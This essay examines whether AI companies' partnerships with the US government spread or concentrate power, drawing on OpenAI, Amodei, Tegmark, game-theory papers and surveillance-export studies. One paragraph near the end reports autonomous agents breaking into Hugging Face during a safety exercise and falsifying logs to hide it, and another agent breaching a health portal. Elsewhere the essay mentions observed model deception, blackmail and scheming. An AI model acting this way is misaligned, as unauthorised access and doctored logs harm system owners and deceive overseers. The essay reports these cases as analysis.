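# "Democratic AI": whether partnership with one government spreads or concentrates power

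## What "democratic AI" means and which kinds of power are at stake

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched OpenAI for Countries, with the stated aim of spreading "democratic AI". It offered to help foreign governments build data centres and to supply their citizens with a localised ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were that people are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, that governments do not use AI to amass control, and that companies compete in a free market. It also said that partnering closely with the US government was the best way to advance such AI.

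That last claim is part of a wider dispute. Several AI companies and many US officials argue that developers should ally with democratic governments, above all the United States, so that authoritarian states do not control the technology. Critics answer that such partnerships (standing arrangements in which a developer supplies a government or coordinates policy with it) strengthen one country, its executive and a handful of firms. Within a week of the launch, one critic, Hendrix (2025), wrote in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* that he doubted close work with Washington could advance democratic AI when, in his view, US democracy was itself faltering.

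None of OpenAI's three examples mentions the supplier's nationality. Freedom to direct an AI system depends on the product, restraint in using it depends on the customer's behavior, and competition depends on the market. A French or Brazilian company could therefore satisfy all three while an American one could fail. OpenAI needs a separate argument for its claim about the US government, to which it devoted one sentence in the announcement.

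### AI from democracies and AI under public control

In policy debate, "democratic AI" often means AI from the United States and its allies. The phrase can also describe a procedure in which the public helps to decide an AI's rules.

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically, within the law, what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then decides by a transparent method. The sample questions included whether an assistant should give medical or legal advice and how it should treat a public figure about whom groups disagree. On such matters, the company wrote, "No single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions."

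OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a program that received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and required each of the ten winning teams to try its method on at least 500 people. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced chatbot guidelines, including one on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But many teams saw public opinion shift from one day to the next, and some found that people recruited online were already more optimistic about AI. In the Philippines, speech-recognition tools worked poorly for the languages participants spoke.

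OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to be binding, at least for the time being, though it later announced a team to build public input into its models. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizen deliberation, objects that participants only advised while the company kept the power to decide, and it compares the exercise to market research. The institute is promoting a rival process, and "market research" is a harsh description of work whose code and findings OpenAI published. But OpenAI's statement that the experiments were not meant to be binding supports the institute's main objection.

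The blogger Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that majorities can use public control to override minorities. He imagines an 80% Catholic town that votes on every building and so never allows its Muslims a mosque. He also cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, and is glad that chatbots do not follow the majority on this. The grant programme had the same problem on a small scale. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting overrode them. Public control of AI would therefore need protections for minorities, as elected government does.

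*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that AI companies used "democratisation" for four different aims: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of the profits, and public influence over its governance. The first three widen access, but a public that helps govern AI may well choose to restrict access, for instance to a drug-discovery tool that can also find new toxins. The four aims do not include building AI in a democratic country. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reserves the phrase "democratic AI" for AI under democratic governance, which is close to the opposite of how OpenAI was using it by then.

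### How OpenAI's use of the phrase changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the geopolitical meaning in a *Washington Post* article in July 2024. The world faced a choice, he wrote, between AI advanced by the United States and its allies, which would open access and spread benefits, and an authoritarian AI that regimes would use to entrench themselves; there was "no third option". Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, lists the four steps he proposed for a US-led coalition:

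- security strong enough to keep its lead
- far more data centres and power plants
- a "commercial diplomacy" policy covering export controls and foreign investment
- new models for setting global norms, for which he pointed to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names

Altman also wrote that democratic AI was ahead because the American political system had empowered American companies and researchers. Here "democratic AI" can only mean AI made in a democracy. He thought the government was moving too slowly, and told Axios that he did not see the seriousness the matter warranted (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

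Three months later, the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI (2024) responded the same day, writing that democracies should keep the lead in AI, guided by freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It also listed the values that would guide its own national security work, and under "Democratic Values" it promised to "democratize access" to the technology. The statement therefore addressed both which countries should lead in AI and who could use the product.

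The clearest shift from one meaning to the other came in March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, began with principles that a citizen of any country could hold a government to, much like the three examples of the later launch. He then urged Washington to help other countries commit to deploying AI "in line with democratic principles set out by the US government", and proposed sorting countries into tiers. The top tier was for states that deploy AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedoms. The middle tier was for countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China or its close partners, which would themselves get nothing. A country with free elections but lax customs enforcement would presumably land in the middle tier, so "democratic" here partly means "trusted by the United States".

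The argument starts from the premise that AI should follow democratic principles. It adds that the United States is a democracy and that its companies build the leading systems. It concludes that those systems are democratic AI, and that every country that adopts them makes the world's AI more democratic. The argument uses "democratic" first as a standard for how people develop and use AI, then as a label for where the AI comes from.

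A defender can argue that American companies answer to laws passed by an elected Congress, so American voters have some say over what the companies do, while Chinese citizens have no comparable say over theirs. This is a fair point about Americans, but it does little for a nurse in Nairobi whose clinic relies on ChatGPT, since she has no vote in the United States. The argument also fits poorly with the 2023 statement that not even a country should dictate the rules. That statement does not strictly contradict Lehane's text, though, because it was about how chatbots answer questions and Lehane was writing about how states deploy AI.

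OpenAI also dropped part of the definition before the launch. In its economic blueprint of January 2025, it wanted to prevent governments from using AI to control their citizens "or to threaten or coerce other states", and Lehane repeated those words in March. In May, OpenAI kept only the part about amassing control. It called its list "examples", so the omission may mean nothing, but the omitted words were the only ones about what one state can do to another, and the launch was addressed to foreign governments.

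Hendrix records that the day after the launch, Altman told a Senate committee he wanted "the whole world on the US stack". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* reported Lehane's remark that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. It also said that people in the United States and elsewhere disagreed a good deal about what "democratic AI" meant.

By 2026 the emphasis had returned to public control. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, put "democratization" first among five principles and defined it as access for everyone together with key decisions taken through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". He warned of a few companies controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whereas in 2024 he had warned of authoritarian governments. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that he did not offer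 a field of competing providers as the alternative. If decentralisation means that everybody has access, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still count as decentralising. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) kept the pledge to resist the consolidation of power, but its one-line version of the principle left out democratic processes. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced help for the bodies that oversee governments' use of AI.

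### Three kinds of power

Who gains from a partnership depends partly on who holds each piece of the technology. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. The AI stack is the set of layers that a service needs: chips, data centres, data, models, security and applications. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product, such as an advanced chip, to a foreign buyer. If a chip has no substitute, a state that can refuse the licence for it has power over every layer above it, even those that others own.

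"Power" also needs to be divided into kinds, because a partnership can spread one kind while concentrating another. Power between countries is how far one state can compel or exclude others. Power within a country is how far the executive can act without the consent of the legislature, courts and citizens. Corporate power is how far a few companies decide what AI does and who may use it. OpenAI's May 2025 definition covers power within a country, in its example about governments amassing control, and corporate power, in its example about competition. After the cut, it does not cover power between countries.

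OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates shows how a partnership can affect each kind of power differently. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* describes a plan to resist the spread of authoritarian technology by helping an oppressive Gulf autocracy deliver AI services across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and reports that some experts were sceptical. If the project works as intended, the Emirates, a small state, will have advanced AI capacity that it can offer to others, and other states will find it harder to shut it out of the technology. That would spread power between countries, but only somewhat, because Washington can still refuse licences for the next shipment of chips.

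Inside the Emirates, however, the project is likely to concentrate power. The rulers gain a tool for administration, and potentially for surveillance, and no legislature there has the power to stop them from misusing it. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* raises a related worry about whether a version of ChatGPT localised for an undemocratic customer would discuss political dissent or religious freedom as it does elsewhere. The customer's government might decide that, or OpenAI and US officials might, but the public there would not. OpenAI also gains power, because it gets a state as a customer and a base from which to serve the region. The project might therefore spread AI and strengthen an autocrat at the same time.

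### Why "spreads" needs a baseline

Even for a single kind of power, whether a deal spreads or concentrates it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Emirates had made no deal, for example, the country would have less compute and its rulers would have fewer tools. Compared with that scenario, the project spreads capability across borders and concentrates power within the country.

If a Chinese company would otherwise have built something similar, the rulers would have had their tools anyway. The partnership then affects power at home only to the extent that American and Chinese suppliers allow their customers to do different things. Between countries, it affects whether the American or Chinese government can cut off the supply. The partnership looks best under this comparison, at least to anyone who trusts the United States more than China.

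Finally, the same project concentrates power compared with shared control, in which several countries jointly own the data centres or hold the weights and none can cut off the others alone. The project gives the United States a veto that it would otherwise have had to share.

Much of the disagreement over democratic AI is about which comparison to make, though the parties seldom say so. When Altman wrote that there was no third option, he used the authoritarian supplier as the baseline. In its national security principles of July 2026, OpenAI similarly compared supplying the United States and its allies with a world in which authoritarian states have advanced AI and those countries do not. Hendrix disputes the premise that there are only two options. He writes that American firms are betting that the contest stays between the United States and China, while Europeans increasingly want their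 own AI stack and India hopes to offer another alternative. He adds that frontier models may become a commodity, a possibility that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had raised. If many suppliers offer models that are good enough, a country gives up much less by refusing the American offer.

The right baseline for judging a deal depends on which alternatives were realistic. The argument that China would otherwise supply the customer is strong where a Chinese company has made a credible bid, but weak where the customer would never have accepted it or China had no chips to spare. Critics' alternatives must also be realistic. Shared control may be the fairest standard, but no consortium exists to supply a government that needs compute next year.

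## The case for a lead by democracies, and the objection that it feeds a race

Altman's claim that there was "no third option" compresses a longer argument. Its fullest version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever holds it a large advantage over everyone who does not.
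2. Someone will build it soon, whatever any one country decides.
3. Authoritarian rulers would use it to entrench themselves at home and to coerce other states.
4. Courts, legislatures and elections restrain democratic governments better than anything restrains authoritarian ones.
5. Democracies can gain and keep a lead only if AI companies and governments work together.

The conclusion is that companies should form partnerships with democratic governments, so that democracies get there first.

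Most of these premises are empirical. Events will eventually show whether the advantage is large, whether someone builds the technology soon, and whether a lead requires companies and states to cooperate. Some evidence already exists of how authoritarian rulers use AI. The premise about democracies is partly factual, since it depends on whether courts and legislatures stop a government from misusing AI, but it also involves a judgement about how much misuse by a democracy people should accept to avoid domination by an autocracy. The conclusion depends on a further judgement that a world led by the United States is better than the alternatives, and people in Lagos or Jakarta may rank those differently.

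*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning for expecting a lead in AI to bring a large advantage. Once AI systems do most AI research, better systems produce their successors faster, so even a small gap between the leader and the rest keeps growing. The leader can then use its lead to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* and thought a lead of only months could be decisive.

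Forecasts differ on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a slower forecast from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that estimates have shortened quickly since then.

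The argument also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that the people who build such a system will be able to control it, an assumption Amadori and colleagues call central to this way of thinking. The second is that a lead will last long enough to be useful. Most of the objections concern one of these two assumptions.

### The entente strategy

In October 2024, Amodei turned the premises into a plan in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This would give the coalition a clear advantage in powerful AI, though perhaps only a temporary one. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage describing the plan to attack it.

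The coalition then uses the advantage to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries if they support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain and giving up the competition.

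Amodei hoped the plan might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, though he called that the optimistic outcome. The plan deliberately concentrates power in a coalition and shares the benefits with countries that join. The passage does not mention giving those countries a vote on what the coalition does or who may stay in it, so a member could become richer but also easier to coerce.

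Aschenbrenner would wait longer before making China an offer. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes doing so once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in exchange China would accept limits on who may build such systems. He reasoned that China would agree because it would know it could not win. But a promise of non-interference leaves the Communist Party free to use AI against China's citizens, so this deal would achieve stability partly by giving up the aim of preventing AI-enabled repression.

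### The dangers Amodei sees on his own side

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and worries that its owner could use it for armies of autonomous drones, surveillance of all communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice good enough to help someone seize power. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse inhumane ones, but an autocrat with enough AI would no longer need those people.

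Amodei then ranks the likely abusers by severity. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. A company could, for example, use its products to manipulate vast numbers of users.

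Companies from democracies often build data centres abroad, and a host government could seize one and use its AI for its own purposes. Amodei thinks this less serious than the danger from China, because seized hardware would let a government run frontier models but not develop better ones. Still, the entente strategy could itself create the danger, because the more computing power the coalition places abroad to win friends, the more there is to seize.

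He would therefore arm democracies with AI "carefully and within limits". He thinks they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance of their own citizens and mass propaganda. He sees legitimate uses for autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, so he asks for guardrails on them. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He doubts existing law is enough. He writes that the US Constitution probably would not stop the government from recording every conversation held in public, and that AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

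The restraint of democratic governments then depends on limits that legislators still have to enact. Amodei says that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Yet he does not propose that companies hold back until the new laws exist, and in the same section he defends Anthropic's supply of AI to American intelligence and defence agencies. If the laws never pass, the company will have strengthened the executive without those limits in place.

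He wants a stricter chip policy than Washington has followed. He would sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because he thinks China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expects the critical period to fall within those years. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

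### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark, whose MIT research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, objects that Amodei has misjudged what kind of race this is. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks AI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks so because researchers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people, than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West scales quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

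If he is right, the comparison between political systems no longer matters. American courts restrain officials better than Chinese courts do, but that doesn't help if neither government controls the AI system.

Tegmark proposes that countries keep developing "tool AI", which people can control and which does specific jobs such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set national safety standards, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and would block AGI until its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe. He expects the United States and China to do this out of self-interest and then to push other countries to follow. But each would have to believe that the other's standards were real, because a government that suspected its rival of building AGI under a lenient regulator would have a reason to relax its own standards.

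Amodei rejects the pessimists' view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, which he says treats a vague argument about incentives as proof. He writes that in practice models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. But he also says developers have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming, and that loss of control is a real risk. He and Tegmark therefore disagree about how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5% and the chance of lasting AI-enabled tyranny at 50% will probably side with Amodei, and someone who reverses those numbers will probably side with Tegmark.

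### The Manhattan Trap

Even a government that shares Tegmark's fear might build the system. Katzke and Futerman (2025) show why in *The Manhattan Trap*, using invented numbers. In their example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military supremacy. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds and accepts the 10% risk rather than the 20% one. It would hold back if the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10%.

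Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous under the same assumptions needed to justify it. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a military advantage large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and that governments are rational and know this.

The most immediate danger is war. A rational rival would regard the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip plants before the work was complete. The United States could avoid that risk if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. The rival could keep up by spying,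 but if that failed it would have more reason to attack.

The same assumptions also make a superintelligence harder to control. To beat every other military and AI system at once, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If it were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

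Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, a situation in which each would rather hold back as long as it believes that the other will. With their illustrative payoffs, one state's results look like this:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

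The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, set here at 2. If it were 9, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of trust is enough. Amodei's "eternal 1991" amounts to a claim that a victory by democracies would be worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because of the risks of war, loss of control and despotism along the way. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether to race even if they accepted the same mathematics.

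Katzke and Futerman think verifying an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can detect. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add to the evidence. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement is therefore easier to check now than it is likely to be later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

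The danger of war is the most disputed part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously, but they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop what looks like harmless research. They also expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a preventive attack is less likely, but the advantage that was supposed to justify the race is also smaller.

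The argument also applies only to a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say that an effort to keep a general technological advantage need not involve such a race. Their objection therefore covers the entente strategy, because it calls for fast scaling and military superiority, but not a contract to supply a foreign health ministry with a chatbot. A partnership that starts outside the objection can later fall under it, for instance if the data centres it pays for are used to train a much more powerful model.

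### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the other unlisted assumption, that a lead will last. He examines the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. He argues that dropping the rules makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down appreciably, and winning the race adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

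Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from 2024. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri points to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change employers. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had hindered innovation among the firms affected.

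These figures show that past leads were short, but gaps on a test also shrink when every good model approaches the maximum score. The measurements are also old by the end of 2026. More importantly, advocates of a lead expect the leader to pull away once AI does most AI research, which would make the experience of 2024 a poor guide. Nobody can yet show whether this will happen.

Abiri's claim that rules barely slow developers down is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. But he argues persuasively that governments settle for declarations because each side fears that binding limits would restrain it more than its rival. He notes that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first global AI safety summit in 2023, was to meet again.

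Abiri is criticizing deregulation, however, and a government can work with AI companies while regulating them. Amodei, for example, wants both chip controls and laws that make companies disclose more about their systems. So Abiri's criticism applies to a partnership to the extent that the company gets looser rules as part of the deal.

### What a lead could buy

The usual reply to these critics is that a lead gives a country time. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead gives the United States "room to maneuver", because it can "cash in" part of the lead on safety work at the critical moment. Only a country that is far ahead can pause and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength.

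Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coalition is 12 months ahead of its rival and wants to pause development for 6 months to make its next system safe. If partnership between its companies and governments lengthens the lead to 18 months, through tighter security and stricter chip controls, the coalition can pause and still be 12 months ahead. Suppose instead that the rival sees the partnership as a threat, invests heavily in its own programme and steals some of the coalition's research, so that the lead shrinks to 4 months. The coalition must then cut its safety work by 2 months or let the rival overtake it.

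Without the partnership, the coalition could have paused and kept a 6-month lead. In this example the partnership therefore extends a lead that was already long enough, at the risk of making it too short. The safety plan still works if the rival's response outweighs the partnership's gains by no more than 6 months. The average lead is misleading here because if leads of 18 and 4 months are equally likely, the average of 11 months looks ample, but the coalition has a 50% chance of falling short.

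The argument would favour the partnership if the coalition started only 3 months ahead. That lead is too short for the pause, but a partnership that added 6 months would make it long enough.

Each critic in effect questions one of the numbers. Tegmark would say the safety work might take decades, so an 18-month lead is no better than a 4-month one. Katzke and Futerman expect the rival to respond severely, possibly even by attacking. If Abiri is right about how fast AI spreads, a 6-month pause could shorten the lead by more than 6 months, because the rival keeps working while it copies what the coalition has already done.

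Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration, while seeking global dominance in AI, has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. They also doubt that Washington could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war and then impose its terms on Beijing without unacceptable losses. The time gained through a lead improves safety only if whoever controls the lead is willing to use it for that purpose, and a partnership gives the government more influence over that decision.

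### The argument in 2026

By 2026 Amodei himself was arguing for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. In 2024 Amodei had wanted the coalition to scale quickly, and in January 2026 he had described himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, except perhaps to prevent biological attacks.

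He can hold these views together if he thinks that democracies now have a lead and should give up part of it. But in taking the new position, he accepts much of what the critics said about speed. The position also makes the problem of motive more apparent, because President Trump still talks about AI mainly as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will continue to lead China and everyone else.

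VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that a frontier company in a democracy that leads the field could not reliably control its agents, although they do not show that a future system would permanently escape human control.

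The size of the United States' lead is uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the country has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Anthropic writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, which is compatible with McGuire's view because Chinese developers have already come close to American models with much less hardware. If McGuire is right, the situation resembles the close race that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which the rival has less reason to attack because it still hopes to win, but neither side feels able to stop for safety work.

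It is also unclear whether China is racing, at least towards superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Rendall and colleagues see no sign of a race in what Beijing says and does in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative of such a race. This evidence is not conclusive, because a secret programme would leave little public trace. But if China is not racing, the premise that someone will soon build superintelligence regardless is much weaker, and an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

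In late September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China said it respected the American wording but kept its own.

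The agreement left most details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

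In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reports that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. These plans count against the claim that the rivals cannot cooperate on AI at all. Rendall and colleagues think joint work on safety could succeed even if broader agreements fail, and it would make whichever country won the race more likely to know how to control what it had built.

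But neither a warning channel nor an exchange of testing methods requires either side to slow down, or lets one side check whether the other has. An agreement to pause together would do much more. If both sides in the example paused for 6 months, the coalition would finish its safety work and still be 12 months ahead.

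## Whether the supplier's country changes how governments use AI

The argument that democracies should lead in AI assumes that AI from a democracy is less likely to be used for repression. If an autocrat could buy the same surveillance system from California or Shenzhen and use it the same way, spreading American AI would do little for the people he rules.

A supplier could influence how a government uses AI through its product's design, for example by building a chatbot that refuses to draw up lists of dissidents. It could also set conditions, banning certain uses and cutting off customers who ignore the ban. The buyer's institutions matter too, because a court or a free press may stop a government from misusing a system wherever it came from. The supplier's country matters only to the extent that design and conditions have effects that don't depend on those institutions.

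Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the supplier's country by randomly giving some governments American systems and others Chinese systems, then comparing what the governments do. Instead, they have studied who buys surveillance technology and tested how models from each country respond to political requests.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest across China from 2014 to 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 (figures from ScienceBlog). After unrest in an area, the authorities bought more facial-recognition AI, and those purchases reduced later unrest.

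The purchases also gave companies that won police contracts access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train their software. These companies then became more likely to export. The Chinese government's demand for political control therefore helped shape products that other governments can buy.

The study shows that AI can help an autocratic government keep control. Because it covers one country and one technology, it doesn't show whether a foreign supplier would have made any difference.

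### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

In a later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) started from a Carnegie Endowment list of surveillance deals, searched companies' websites and the press for more, and checked the results by hand. They found 1,488 deals among the 100 largest economies between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 238 of them, with buyers in 83 countries, and American companies made 211, with buyers in 57.

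Raw counts can mislead because rich countries buy more of everything, so the study compares sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. It also adjusts for the size of each economy and the distance between them. It examines whether the gap depends on the buyer's political system, separating mature democracies from autocracies and weak democracies.

Chinese companies were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, beyond any such difference for other technologies. The figure for American companies was −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 2 to 42 points for China and −17 to 14 for the United States, so the true difference between the two countries could be small.

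American companies did sell to such governments. The average autocracy or weak democracy had 8.5 deals, including 0.8 with American suppliers and 2.2 with Chinese ones. Nearly two thirds were with companies from other countries, and the exporters in the data include Germany and Israel. Comparing only American and Chinese AI therefore leaves out most of this market.

The timing of the purchases is more informative. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal with a Chinese company in the same year. The lower estimate, from the simplest version of the calculation, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Imports from the United States did not rise with unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more from China when they had unrest.

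This is the best evidence that the supplier's country matters, but it doesn't show why. Chinese products may be cheaper or better suited to political control, or Beijing may subsidise the sales. American companies may turn such customers away. If American companies replaced Chinese ones and kept selling as they do now, governments facing protests might find it harder to buy surveillance systems, unless they bought from one of the many other exporters.

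The study also counts deals without tracking how governments used the equipment. It relies heavily on announcements and could therefore miss embarrassing sales that American companies might keep quiet, although at least one did publicise a deal with Kuwait. The 2025 revision still uses data that end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. A general-purpose model that can read messages and write propaganda may spread differently from a network of cameras.

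### Political content in Chinese models

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require it to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they launch a public service. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the think tank CEIAS.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the others refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist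 known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap shrank on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. The one Chinese model released before the rules took effect also refused least often. But the models date from 2023 and 2025, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

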